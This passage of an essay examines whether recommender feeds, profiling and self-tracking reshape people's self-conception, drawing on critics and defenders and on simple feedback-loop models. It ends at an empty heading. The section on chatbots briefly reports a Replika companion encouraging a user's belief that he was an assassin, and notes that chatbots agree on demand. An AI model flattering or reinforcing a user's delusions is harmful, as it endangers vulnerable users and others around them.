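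They added that a failed prediction can't damage the system, because the software uses the failure to improve. That may describe the software fairly, but it doesn't make refusal impossible. If Ines skips every anxiety video, she makes her profile more accurate, but she has still refused the videos. Platforms also do sometimes ask people about themselves. Instagram, for example, now invites users to read and correct a list of their interests.

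In *A New Algorithmic Identity* (2011), the American media scholar John Cheney-Lippold examined how marketing companies infer categories of identity from people's browsing. One of these companies, Quantcast, estimated a visitor's gender from the sites they visited and could change its estimate as they visited others. In his book *We Are Data* (2017), Cheney-Lippold put such categories in quotation marks to distinguish a man from a "man", someone whose data currently fits a company's pattern for men. In a passage that Truthdig published as *How Our Worlds Are Decided for Us From Behind the Computational Curtain*, he wrote that people are "made of data", but only "when that data is made useful".

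Cheney-Lippold therefore expects people to receive different treatment and the categories to keep shifting. In his account, people lose their say over what the categories mean. He showed well enough that companies classify people this way. But people can't adopt a label they never see, so a hidden "man" label could change a woman's advertisements for years without changing her idea of herself.

More recent writers often don't explain how a company's profile of a person comes to shape that person's idea of themselves. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) argues that recommenders "reduce human identity to an algorithmically constructed profile" and may limit personal growth, and so narrow the person themselves. However, all models simplify, and a profile can simplify a person without changing them. Showing that people have started to live according to their profiles requires separate evidence.

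### Steering and self-disclosure

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, argued that technology companies influence people's behaviour to make it easier to predict. In her account, the companies collect more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, turn the surplus into predictions and sell them to business customers. Competition pushes the companies to make their predictions more accurate, and the surest way to do that is to get people to act as predicted. A company can send a prompt at the right moment, arrange a situation so that only one action is convenient, or reward an action until it becomes a habit.

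On Zuboff's account, two people can receive quite different prompts and both end up in the same shop. She thought companies cared little about people's beliefs as long as their behavior was predictable. She most feared that people would lose independent standards, because they need privacy and an open future to form their own purposes.

She had better evidence than the philosophers, including two randomised experiments at Facebook. On the day of the 2010 American elections, researchers showed some 60 million users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had voted, and estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes. In 2012, they hid some emotional posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week, and the share of emotional words in those users' own posts changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. These experiments show that a platform can change behaviour a little, which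 matters when it has so many users, but they did not measure what users believed about themselves.

The writer Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff had taken the companies' sales talk too seriously. A business that sells advertising has reason to exaggerate its power over customers, and Doctorow thought the companies' power came more from market dominance than from mind control. His objection seems right for Zuboff's larger claims, since a patent or a pitch to advertisers shows only what a company hopes to do.

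The Korean-born philosopher Byung-Chul Han emphasised manipulation less than people's eagerness to take part. In *Psychopolitics* (2014), he argued that power now works by inviting people to share, rate and improve themselves. In his account, they hand over intimate information because doing so feels like freedom, and they treat their lives as projects for whose failure only they are to blame. In *The Expulsion of the Other* (2016), he explained personalised conformity as a result of everyone trying to be authentic. People compare themselves with one another and settle on the kinds of difference that sell. Ines's colleagues, for example, might each have a distinctive hobby but present it with the same sort of photograph and caption.

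Han thus claims both convergence and a loss of independent standards. He supports these claims with short reflections on Foucault, Bentham and Orwell, but tests neither. If willing disclosure is a sign of domination, he also needs a way to recognise disclosure that is simply willing, and he doesn't give one. Marcuse had the same problem in accounting for contented people.

People who post a lot online can still keep much of themselves private. In *It's Complicated* (2014), the researcher danah boyd describes a teenager she calls Carmen, who wanted her friends, but not her mother, to know that she was sad about a break-up. Carmen posted a line from "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Her mother thought it was cheerful, but her friends knew that the characters in the Monty Python film sing it during a crucifixion, and they got in touch. Although Carmen's post was public, she was using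 it for her own purposes and knew how she felt.

### Why the coffee shops look alike

In *Filterworld* (2024), Kyle Chayka, a journalist at The New Yorker, argued that personalisation produces sameness. While travelling in the 2010s, he kept finding independent cafés with white tiles, reclaimed wood and hanging bulbs, in cities that had little else in common. He attributed the resemblance to owners copying what did well on Instagram, Yelp and Google Maps to attract customers who used them.

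This mechanism is more specific than Han's, and it can make videos more alike in style even when people's feeds cover very different subjects. A platform may send running videos to Ines and woodworking videos to her colleague, but the people who make those videos compete under similar ranking rules. If showing a face and asking a question in the first three seconds keeps viewers watching, both kinds of video will soon open that way.

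Chayka's evidence comes from his own travels, interviews and a period without algorithmic feeds. His sample is clearly biased, as he admits, because he used to find cafés by typing "hipster coffee shop" into Yelp and so was searching for the resemblance he then observed. He also acknowledges that writers were complaining about interchangeable airports and cities in the 1990s. To show that feeds made cafés more alike, someone would have to compare cafés that depend on feeds with cafés that don't, over the same years.

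One of his interviews bears more directly on how people see themselves. Valerie Peter, a student in Manchester, had always thought leg warmers hideous. Then they filled her feeds on TikTok, Instagram and Pinterest, and she found she had bought a pair. It troubled her that she could no longer tell what she really liked. But she wore them only a few times before putting them at the back of her closet, so she seems to have kept her old taste. The feeds may have changed what she did and made her less sure of her taste, which is a smaller change than no longer believing she had her own taste.

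### Marcuse on Spotify, and among the chatbots

Some writers have kept Marcuse's framework and changed the examples. *Herbert Marcuse and Social Media* (Fuchs, 2016) applies Marcuse's ideas about technological rationality and labour to digital platforms. Fuchs has long argued that users do unpaid work when they produce data for advertisers to buy. If so, Ines and her boss do the same unpaid work, however different their feeds are. This claim is about the economy, and it could be true even if neither of them had changed.

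In *Technē to algorithm*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Otago, Karahan Alp (2026) argues that on Spotify "personalisation conceals processes of standardisation and commodification". Listeners hear different songs, but the company turns all their listening into data for prediction. Karahan Alp contrasts Spotify with Resonate, a cooperative streaming service with shared ownership and more open rules. Resonate shows that a music service can be organised differently, but comparing the two can't establish how Spotify affects listeners, because people who join a cooperative probably differed from other listeners beforehand, and two people whose habits are processed in the same way can still have nothing in common.

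A 2026 paper in the journal AI & Society extends the worry to chatbots and service robots. Inci Toral-Manson, a professor of marketing, and her colleagues propose that people who keep talking to sociable machines adjust themselves to what the machines can handle, a result they call "robotoid humanness". According to Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), they argue that disagreement from other people helps someone revise their idea of themselves, whereas a chatbot agrees on demand. The researchers expect the effect to grow when systems anticipate people's wants, write their emails and dating profiles, and imitate intimacy.

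The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* reports that the researchers "found" such effects, but their paper is theoretical. It proposes experiments to test whether people's language becomes clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations, and whether this happens most with the most humanlike machines. Even a positive result would only show a change in how people express themselves. That can happen without a change in how they see themselves, as when parents speak simply to a two-year-old for years.

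### Brown's two-sided argument

Unlike most of these critics, the philosopher Étienne Brown holds that the same feed can both frustrate people and teach them something. He separates two parts of authenticity: acting on desires that one endorses on reflection, and understanding oneself well enough to know what those desires are. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. She fails on the first count every day she practises law, and she may also have failed on the second before a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer.

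The critical half of the argument starts with the fact that a twelve-second view looks the same in a log whatever the viewer's reason for watching. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in the 1970s that choices alone do not reveal what a person prefers. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed. Viewing time is an even worse guide, because people rarely decide to watch a video for twelve seconds. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires "by design".

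This goes a little too far. A poor signal produces mistakes, but not necessarily all in the same direction. To show that feeds work against people's considered wishes, he also needs to show that eye-catching items are more often the ones people would rather not watch. This is plausible, and platforms that penalise clickbait seem to accept it, but it is a factual claim that will hold for some people and subjects more than others. His best evidence also complicates Sen's point. In the experiment he cites on screen-time limits, people revealed a second-order desire through their behaviour, by committing to limits in advance. So a recommender could learn something about such desires from behaviour if it gave more weight to choices people make with time to think.

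In the hopeful half, Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who noticed that Netflix was recommending her more and more series with lesbian or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". She came to realise that she was bisexual. Brown also invents the case of Hao, a married man in his forties who has always known that he is attracted to men but has given it little thought. His feed fills with LGBTQ+ content, he concludes that he behaves like a member of that community, and he decides to explore this side of himself. Friends and relatives often help people understand themselves, and Brown thinks a feed can too, partly because it draws on things people don't tell their friends.

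If he is right, some feeds broaden how people see themselves, since House ended up with a richer description of herself. A critic would ask whether the feed contributed anything, because House may have been watching such series because she was already changing. The recommendations would then have reflected the change rather than caused it. People who drew no conclusion from similar recommendations also don't write articles about them. A single account can show that a feed may prompt self-discovery, but not how often it does.

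Another philosopher, Casey Doyle, objects to the idea of learning one's own mind from an algorithm. His example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's mood from tone of voice. He argues that someone who says "I'm angry, my band has informed me so" has given up a job that only they can do. He also objects that such systems apply generalisations about groups to individuals, who are entitled to be treated as exceptions.

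Brown replies that House and Hao used their feeds to raise questions and then answered those questions for themselves, without deferring to anything. On Brown's view, Doyle's argument applies only to people who take the verdict at face value. Brown also defends reasoning from groups, arguing that someone deciding whether to have a child would be sensible to ask how parenthood has suited people with similar lives and personalities.

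He worries more that people may be wrong about why they are shown certain content. Farah, another invented user, has left a conservative Muslim upbringing and thinks of herself as progressive. Her feed is full of material for conservative Muslim women, so she decides that she must still be behaving like one and cuts down contact with her relatives. In fact, the system chose the material because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. She has changed her life to overcome a trait she may not have. Hao could be making the same mistake if he lives in the Castro, San Francisco's best-known gay neighbourhood, but it would harm him less because he already knew he was bisexual.

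Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain whether "users like you" means people with the same habits or people with the same postcode. He admits his two aims may conflict. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she would probably never have asked for the one that set her thinking. He suggests a platform could show users which groups they behave like and ask whether they want more of the same.

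### Reading one's own profile

Telling people how a system classifies them could also make the classification more powerful. In *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts*, Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022) start from a similar philosophical position to Brown's but worry more about this risk. Drawing on Frankfurt, Charles Taylor and Marya Schechtman, they argue that people form a self-conception freely only if they can justify it and have some control over it, and that profiling gives them little opportunity for either.

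Schechtman holds that no single moment defines a person, because an event gets its meaning from its place in a life story. Many profiling systems, by contrast, keep only recent data. If Ines watched anxiety videos for two weeks while her father was ill, his illness would be central to her own story of that time. In her profile, the videos could dominate, and the illness that explained them would be missing.

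One remedy is to let her see the profile and dispute or correct it. But Engelmann and colleagues point out that she might then start to believe it, especially if she took it for an objective reading and saw the same labels repeatedly. Her view of herself would then be less independent of the profile.

In 2021, researchers asked 368 American social media users to read about an imaginary platform that combined all its conclusions about them in a single profile, and then to rate a series of statements.

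| Statement about the platform or the profile | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Its algorithms can accurately reflect who I am | 51.1% |
| The profile would tell an accurate story of my life since I joined | 37.9% |
| I would compare the profile with the person I think I am | 84.1% |
| Its predictions would influence what I buy | 34.6% |
| Seeing it would make me re-evaluate my self-concept | 21.5% |
| Seeing it would make me re-evaluate my religious beliefs | 9.2% |

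Most participants were curious about the profile but did not expect it to affect them. More thought it might affect their shopping than their idea of themselves. The paper's subtitle, *Social Media Users Think So, Too*, is hard to reconcile with these answers, though one in five is still a large share of any platform's users.

The participants in the study never saw a profile. They guessed how they would react to one, and people are often poor judges of what influences them. Engelmann and colleagues wonder whether the participants were overconfident. The participants might equally have underestimated their resistance, since a person who expects to take a description seriously may dismiss a real one that wrongly calls her a golfer.

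## Theories of measurement and self-tracking

A step count is harder to dismiss than a profile that wrongly labels someone a golfer, because the wearer chose the tracker and took the steps. Critics of self-tracking therefore worry more about roughly accurate descriptions that people begin to live by than about false ones. Defenders reply that people can use the numbers for their own purposes, and sometimes learn from them things they had hidden from themselves.

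### From health to steps to a streak

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily Fitbit goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

C. Thi Nguyen named value capture after regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. Value capture has three conditions. A person's values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, usually a number. That version then dominates their reasoning in that part of life, without the person adapting it to themselves.

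Suppose Ines decides in January to get healthier, by which she means less stiffness after a day at her desk, enough breath for the stairs, and better moods in the evening. These are hard to check each night, so she aims for 8,000 steps a day. In March, she asks herself whether her back feels better, and it does, so she continues. Ines still judges the step goal by her own idea of health and would drop it if it stopped serving her, so Nguyen would not call this value capture.

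By June, she automatically counts any day with 8,000 steps as healthy, and she turns down a swim with a friend because swimming adds no steps. If asked, she would still say she values health, but she judges whether she is living up to that value by her step count alone. Nguyen calls this application capture. In wholesale capture, she would instead say that her aim was steps.

Her app also shows a streak, the number of days in a row she has met her goal. On the evening before day 120, her knee is sore. If she has walked exactly 8,000 steps every day, a day of complete rest would lower her 120-day average only to 7,933, but it would reset the streak to zero. So the next night she paces the kitchen until eleven. She is now trying to protect the streak rather than reach a number of steps, which had itself already replaced her health as the goal, and keeping the streak going is bad for her knee.

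The pacing alone doesn't prove that the streak has captured her. She may know from experience that one missed day turns into a missed month, and think that avoiding this is worth a sore knee. To tell, an observer would have to find out what would make her stop.

Values are part of self-conception, so wholesale capture changes a person's self-conception by definition. Application capture is harder to classify. Ines still describes her values the same way, but whether she thinks of herself as a healthy person now depends on her watch's readings, a change that a questionnaire about her values would not detect.

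Nguyen's best evidence comes from American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after *US News & World Report* began to rank them. Before the rankings, applicants compared schools with different missions, which made them think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them, and many schools abandoned missions that lowered their rank. Nguyen concedes that the schools may have been responding to incentives, since a lower rank meant fewer donations, but he thinks the students' values changed. The students' online discussions support him only in part, because a high rank also helps a graduate find work, and applicants who discuss rankings online may care about them more than most.

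He has less evidence about trackers. Besides the holiday, he mentions people who told him they had started wearing a Fitbit for their health and, years later, had forgotten about health. In *The Score* (2026), he adds his own diet, which he began to ease his joint pain and continued for the sake of the number on the scale.

### Why a number that travels leaves things out

Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. Only someone who knew the local soil and weather could say how much smaller, which made hides impossible to administer from far away. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can compare and add up acres without knowing anything about the farms. However, records in acres don't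 show whether a plot can feed a family.

Nguyen generalises from this to argue that a large institution needs measures that people with little in common can collect and read in the same way, so it has to leave out whatever takes local knowledge or judgement to see. Marcuse had objected to researchers who rewrote a worker's complaint until they could measure it. Nguyen explains why even a well-meaning organisation would want to do this. For the same reason, he doesn't expect a better metric to solve the problem.

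Apple has to calculate a sleep score from what a watch can record for millions of people, so the score can include Ines's bedtime but not whether she woke up dreading work. Nguyen's phone statistics had a similar gap. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, his screen time rose sharply in a week when he read two translations of Kant on his iPad.

He argues that people discover which goals suit them by living with those goals and noticing whether they feel interested or bored. He was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder routes, but came home rested and happy when he looked for elegant routes and tried to climb them gracefully. Someone who takes a measure as given can't make that kind of adjustment. He doesn't object to values merely because they come from outside, since people get most of theirs from parents, friends and culture. His argument doesn't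 depend on lost autonomy either. People often buy trackers because they want the motivation, and he says he is undecided whether capture they have agreed to violates their autonomy.

This is a good reason to keep goals open to revision, but it doesn't show that measured goals are harder to revise than others. Nguyen spent the first two decades of his life thinking that exercise meant burning calories on a treadmill, a narrow idea he formed without a Fitbit. In *The Score*, he also credits climbing's grading system with teaching him to pay attention to how he moved, which gave him something new to value, although the grades later made him miserable.

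Nguyen acknowledges that metrics are tempting. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe what they can easily understand, and numbers are easy to understand. A clear target, like the rules of a game, also saves people from having to weigh one good thing against another, and it is easy to explain to others. When Nguyen took up yo-yoing, he got odd looks at dinner parties, but everyone would have understood if he had been trying to beat a record.

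Metrics can be useful for the same reasons. A daily target can get a reluctant person to exercise, and shared numbers help millions of people work together to vaccinate a population or cut emissions. Nguyen therefore recommends "value federalism", with common measures for goals that need mass cooperation and personal or local standards for things like fitness.

Nguyen can approve of even an obsession with a number. On Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), a listener named Connor described hiking the Appalachian Trail with his younger dog after his other dog died. He set a target of 300 miles in a year, recorded every hike in a spreadsheet and became "absolutely obsessed" with it. Nguyen called this the ideal story, because Connor was using the score to get more of a life he wanted. Ines can lower her goal from 8,000 steps to 6,000, and Nguyen wouldn't call it value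 capture if she kept adjusting it to suit herself. But she has less control over her measure than Connor had over his, because she can't change what the watch counts as a step.

### The data double

Sociologists had been criticising self-tracking for years before Nguyen wrote about it. Deborah Lupton, one of the most influential, uses the idea of a "data double", which the surveillance researchers Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson introduced in 2000 to mean the version of a person that organisations assemble from data about them. In *The Quantified Self* (2016) and other work, Lupton emphasised that self-trackers also look at their own doubles and act on what they see, which changes their later data.

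Ines's data double includes six hours and ten minutes of sleep and a resting pulse of 62, but not the neighbour's crying baby. If these figures affect how she thinks she is doing and she goes to bed earlier as a result, she changes both herself and the double, creating a feedback loop. Others can also use the double. Some employers have offered staff cheaper health insurance for walking enough, so a step count that she began to collect out of curiosity could affect what she pays.

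Many of these critics draw on Michel Foucault, who argued that people who expect to be watched start to supervise themselves. On this view, people who use a tracker inspect their own bodies as a doctor or employer would, and come to treat them as objects to be managed. Ajana, in *Digital health and the biopolitics of the quantified self*, connects this self-management with the values of a market economy, in which each person is responsible for improving their own performance.

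The critics have shown that companies and employers often address people as managers of their own bodies. They have less evidence that wearers come to see themselves that way, and an advertisement urging people to take control of their sleep isn't evidence that they do. Managing one's body is also not always a loss. A person with diabetes has to manage their blood sugar with or without a sensor, and a sensor may leave them more time to think about other things. The criticism is serious only for people who no longer relate to their bodies in any other way.

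### People who make their own measures

The Quantified Self is also the name of a movement that Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine founded in 2007, with the motto "self-knowledge through numbers". The anthropologists Nafus and Sherman attended the movement's meetings from 2011 and interviewed 16 members in the United States and Europe. In *This One Does Not Go Up to 11* (2014), they reported with surprise that most members held standard ideas of what is healthy rather loosely, even though members ought to be among the first people tracking captures, if it captures anyone.

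A member called Michael tracked his sleep, mood, weight, exercise and much else, though not all at once. He distinguished what might be good for people in general from what worked for him. He often stopped tracking a habit once it had stuck, because he could then feel the difference without the data. Another member, whose glucose monitor uploaded its readings automatically, went back to entering them by hand to stay aware of them. Nafus and Sherman also retell the story of a woman who had tracked her ovulation until she could feel the signs. Whenever her clinic's urine tests contradicted her, more sensitive tests proved her right. These people used numbers to sharpen the inner signals that Marcuse believed industrial society had dulled.

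Nafus and Sherman call this "soft resistance". Members keep changing what they record and why, which leaves their data fragmented and hard for companies to combine. In the process, they stop treating the standard categories as authoritative. The resistance is soft because it is partial, and members still borrow many of their ideas from the industry whose categories they escape. One member remarked that "sometimes people grab on to the frame so hard they break it", meaning that people who take a measure very seriously find out where it fails. This directly challenges Nguyen, who expects people absorbed in a metric to stop noticing its faults.

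But a person can frustrate data companies and still depend on numbers. Michael said that if he skipped his morning routine, which began with weighing himself, he was "off for the rest of the day". Quantified Self's members were also unusual, since many had technical or medical training. The movement asked its speakers to explain what they had learned, so people whose numbers had made them miserable had less reason to volunteer. Nafus and Sherman worked for Intel, which sponsored the movement, as Quantified Self disclosed on its website.

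The philosopher Tamar Sharon thinks that both enthusiasts and critics of self-tracking have paid too little attention to what self-trackers do. Enthusiasts promise autonomy, meaning control over one's own health, while critics fear that surveillance will take autonomy away. Sharon proposes studying how people exercise autonomy in practice. On this approach, people can be autonomous through tracking, by choosing what to measure and deciding what the results mean for them. In *From data fetishism to quantifying selves*, an ethnographic study of the Quantified Self movement, Sharon and Zandbergen found members using data to practise mindfulness, resist social norms and tell others about their lives. They reject the idea that members simply worship numbers as objective truth.

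This defence is strongest for people who can choose and change their measures. An essay published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, argues that people should be able to trace and modify the metrics applied to them. Michael met this condition better than Ines, who uses the score that came with her watch.

### When the number contradicts the person

The movement's motto implies that people don't already know themselves well. At a meeting in 2012, Nafus and Sherman heard a speaker called Angela describe how she had believed she loved her job. She had downloaded an app that prompted her to rate her mood several times a day, and after a while she saw that her ratings at work were "awful". She changed her mind about the job and eventually quit.

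The argument for tracking here is that people often judge their lives from a theory about themselves. Someone who thinks "I love my work" may remember the good days and explain away the rest. Ratings made at the time are harder to explain away. Angela's ratings were also her own, so she was trusting many small reports she had made over one general belief. Accepting a sleep score that a company calculates from wrist movements requires more faith in someone else's judgement.

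Nguyen could still ask whether the mood score had captured her. A mood rating doesn't measure whether a job is worth doing, and nurses and parents of small children might report low moods while doing work they would never give up. If Angela had always wanted a job that made her happy, the app helped her apply her own standard. If she had wanted meaningful work and forgot about it once she saw the graph, she replaced a rich value with a simple one. The story fits both readings, so it can show that a number may change how someone sees herself, but not whether the change was an improvement.

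### Trackers and chatbots

Osler's philosophical chapter *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025) compares trackers with chatbots as ways to learn about oneself. It distinguishes self-knowledge (facts about oneself), self-understanding (how one interprets those facts) and self-narrative (the story of who one is and is becoming). For example, "I slept for six hours" is self-knowledge, "I sleep badly under pressure" is self-understanding, and "I was always the anxious one, but I'm learning to rest" is part of a self-narrative.

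Trackers mainly supply facts, and Osler acknowledges that these can help people. Women have used symptom records to help doctors diagnose endometriosis, a painful condition that doctors often miss. A person in a depressive episode might look at a mood record and see that earlier episodes passed. But trackers supply only facts that are suited to tracking, and Osler worries that people will pay less attention to qualities such as patience and bravery, which are hard to measure. Old records could also make it harder for someone who has recovered from depression to stop thinking of themselves as depressed.

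Chatbots take part in interpreting a user's experiences. If Ines describes a tense meeting and the chatbot replies that she was brave, she may adopt a view of herself that she would not have reached alone. Osler thinks this could help people who are lonely or too embarrassed to confide in anyone. But she also warns that users may defer to a chatbot's interpretation because it seems impartial and well informed, or do the opposite and lead it to confirm whatever story they prefer. Her example of the second danger is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion on the chatbot app Replika had encouraged the belief. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis, so his case is weak evidence about most users.

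The comparison suggests that the two tools suit different tasks. A watch doesn't rely on Ines's opinion of her sleep, so its data can show when she is wrong about how long she slept. A chatbot works mostly from what she types, so it is a poor check on the facts, but it can ask what kept her awake. Osler does not measure how often either kind of tool helps or misleads people.

### Predictions that separate critics from defenders

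Both sides can explain why a person checks a score every morning, but they expect different results when the score conflicts with something else the person cares about, or when the score disappears.

| Situation | If tracking replaces a person's standards | If it serves them |
|---|---|---|
| A false reading contradicts how the wearer feels | The wearer decides the feeling was wrong | The wearer doubts the reading or looks for an explanation |
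| Meeting the target causes pain or boredom | The wearer carries on | The wearer changes the target or drops it |
| The wearer enjoys something the device can't count | They do it less | They do it as often as before |
| The wearer gives up the device after six months | They struggle to say whether a day was good | They judge by feel, and useful habits last |
| Wearers explain in their own words what health means | Their answers become shorter and more alike | Their answers stay varied or grow richer |
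| Wearers guess how they slept before seeing the data | Their guesses get no better, or get worse | Their guesses become more accurate |

Researchers have tested some of these predictions, for instance by giving people false step counts. The marketing researcher Jordan Etkin has tested whether counting an activity makes it less enjoyable. Interviews with tracker owners can show how people explain their choices, but someone in Ines's position in June would sincerely say she was walking for her health. To detect application capture, researchers would have to offer her a choice between health and steps and see which she took.

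Researchers would also have to assign trackers at random, because people who buy one may already like targets. A trial with three groups could test the critics' explanations against each other. One group would get a fixed commercial score, another would design and revise its own measures, and the third would track nothing. If Nguyen is right, the fixed score should do the most damage to people's own standards, and the group that designed its measures should suffer little. If the problem is treating one's body as something to manage, both tracking groups should come to describe themselves in those terms, whether or not they chose what to count.

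## Mathematical models of recommender feedback loops

Experiments on feeds usually last weeks or months, but the critics worry about effects over years. To study longer periods, computer scientists and economists build models with one rule for how a feed chooses items and another for how a person responds, then work out what happens over many rounds. Such a model can show that a loop would narrow or shift people's preferences if the rules were true, but not that the rules are true of anyone. Several of the best-known results depend heavily on a rule that the researchers chose.

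### A feed with two topics

Suppose Ines's app offers only running videos and cookery videos. Let x be the share of her interest that goes to running, which leaves 1 − x for cookery. The feed shows running with share

x^k / (x^k + (1 − x)^k)

where k sets how strongly the feed favours the topic she already prefers. After each round, her interest moves a tenth of the way towards the mix she saw.

If x starts at 0.55 and k is 2, squaring gives 0.3025 for running and 0.2025 for cookery, so running fills about 0.60 of the feed. Her interest in running then rises to about 0.555, and the next feed contains slightly more running. Her interest reaches 0.62 after 10 rounds, 0.76 after 20 and 0.96 after 40.

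Her interest stops moving only where the feed matches it exactly, which for k = 2 happens at 0, 0.5 and 1. The midpoint is unstable, because someone who starts at 0.51 drifts towards 1 and someone who starts at 0.49 drifts towards 0. The two ends are stable, because interest returns to them after a small push away. Two people who began almost alike can both narrow and diverge until they have nothing in common.

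With k = 1, the feed matches her interests, so they do not change. With k below 1, the feed gives her weaker topic a larger share than her interest in it, and the midpoint becomes stable. At k = 0.5, for example, a person whose interest in running is 0.8 sees running two-thirds of the time, and her interest slowly falls to 0.5. The interests of everyone who starts with some interest in both topics become broader and more alike.

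The rule for Ines's response matters as much as k. If her interest does not respond to what she sees, it stays at 0.55 even as the feed narrows and running fills 60 percent of it, or 88 percent if the platform raises k to 10. If her interest does respond, but each round also pulls it a tenth of the way back to where it began, it settles at about 0.69 instead of rising towards 1. Some evidence supports a pull of this kind. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites extensive data in favour of a classic model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people stay attached to their initial opinions.

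### Narrower viewing with fixed tastes

Even if Ines's tastes never change, her feed can narrow much further when the app treats the effects of its own choices as evidence of her tastes. Suppose she watches whatever the app shows, and the app uses each round's viewing to estimate her interest. At k = 2, running's share of the feed is 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and then 0.96 over four rounds, while her real interest in running stays at 0.55.

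In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. They compared six recommenders, including one that ordered items at random and an ideal one based on what each user would actually enjoy. They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number chosen by at least one of them. If Ines and a neighbour have each watched ten videos and have two in common, the result is 2/18, or 0.11.

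When the researchers trained each recommender once, similar users became slightly more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, and the effect soon faded. When they retrained the recommenders every round on choices the recommendations had already influenced, all but the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without serving them correspondingly better. The users whom the recommendations served worst tended to be those who had moved closest to their nearest neighbour.

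This is convergence in what people choose, and the researchers assumed that what people like does not converge. Someone who saw only the viewing logs could easily mistake one for the other. Not every model predicts convergence. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, better predictions lead people with less common tastes away from the most popular title.

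In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) took the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening of 366 Last.fm users, then simulated two more years in which the recommenders were retrained every month. They varied how often users took a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. After the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly, while on Amazon the difference was mild. But at any fixed level of reliance, each person's consumption became less even over time. Full reliance more than doubled the overlap in what Amazon customers bought under three of the eight recommenders, but raised the overlap in what Last.fm users played by about 15 percent at most.

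Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the loop progressively narrows what individuals consume. However, diversity declined at every level of reliance they tested, including zero, where users ignore the recommender. Their rule for unaided choice may be enough to cause this decline, since it drew 40 percent of the options from generally popular items and another 40 percent from the user's past favourites. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, also tracks how evenly a person's consumption is spread across items rather than how many different items they consume. A customer who has bought coffee and tea ten times each scores 0, for perfect evenness. If she then tries cocoa once, her score rises to 0.29, which counts as less diverse, although she has now bought three things instead of two.

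### Two ways to watch twenty videos

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a conflict within the user. They imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips, and a host who takes this for enjoyment and refills the bowl. In their model, the user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and they treat system 2's judgement as what the user really wants.

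After each video, system 1 carries on to the next with probability p, which they call moreishness. Otherwise, system 2 decides. System 2 still has an appetite for more with probability q after each video, and once the appetite has gone, further videos are worth nothing to it. Let v be the average value of a video while the appetite lasts, and W the value of whatever else she could have done in the time. If she opens the app, then on average:

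Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she wanted and the second covers those she watched after she wanted to stop. She stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
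| Holds her considered interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, the platform is trying to make its users happy, but it measures only how long their sessions last, so it can't tell whether the twenty videos a user watched did her any good. If it treats longer sessions as a sign that she is happier and keeps making its content more moreish (harder to stop watching), her engagement rises until she quits the platform.

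In this model, recommenders frustrate second-order desires, as Brown claims, when people watch longer because the videos are more moreish, but serve those desires when the videos are better. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly record fast, reactive choices, which would make recommenders more likely to err by favouring moreish videos.

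In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asked what a user with inconsistent preferences would have to do to steer the feed. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. Each time she refuses the singer, she gives up some pleasure now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proved that users whose foresight exceeds a critical level get their calm music, while the algorithm draws the others towards whatever keeps them listening. A signal that takes the user a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce the foresight they need. The listener's interests stay fixed throughout the session, so the result is about user agency rather than changes in those interests.

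### Interests that follow the feed

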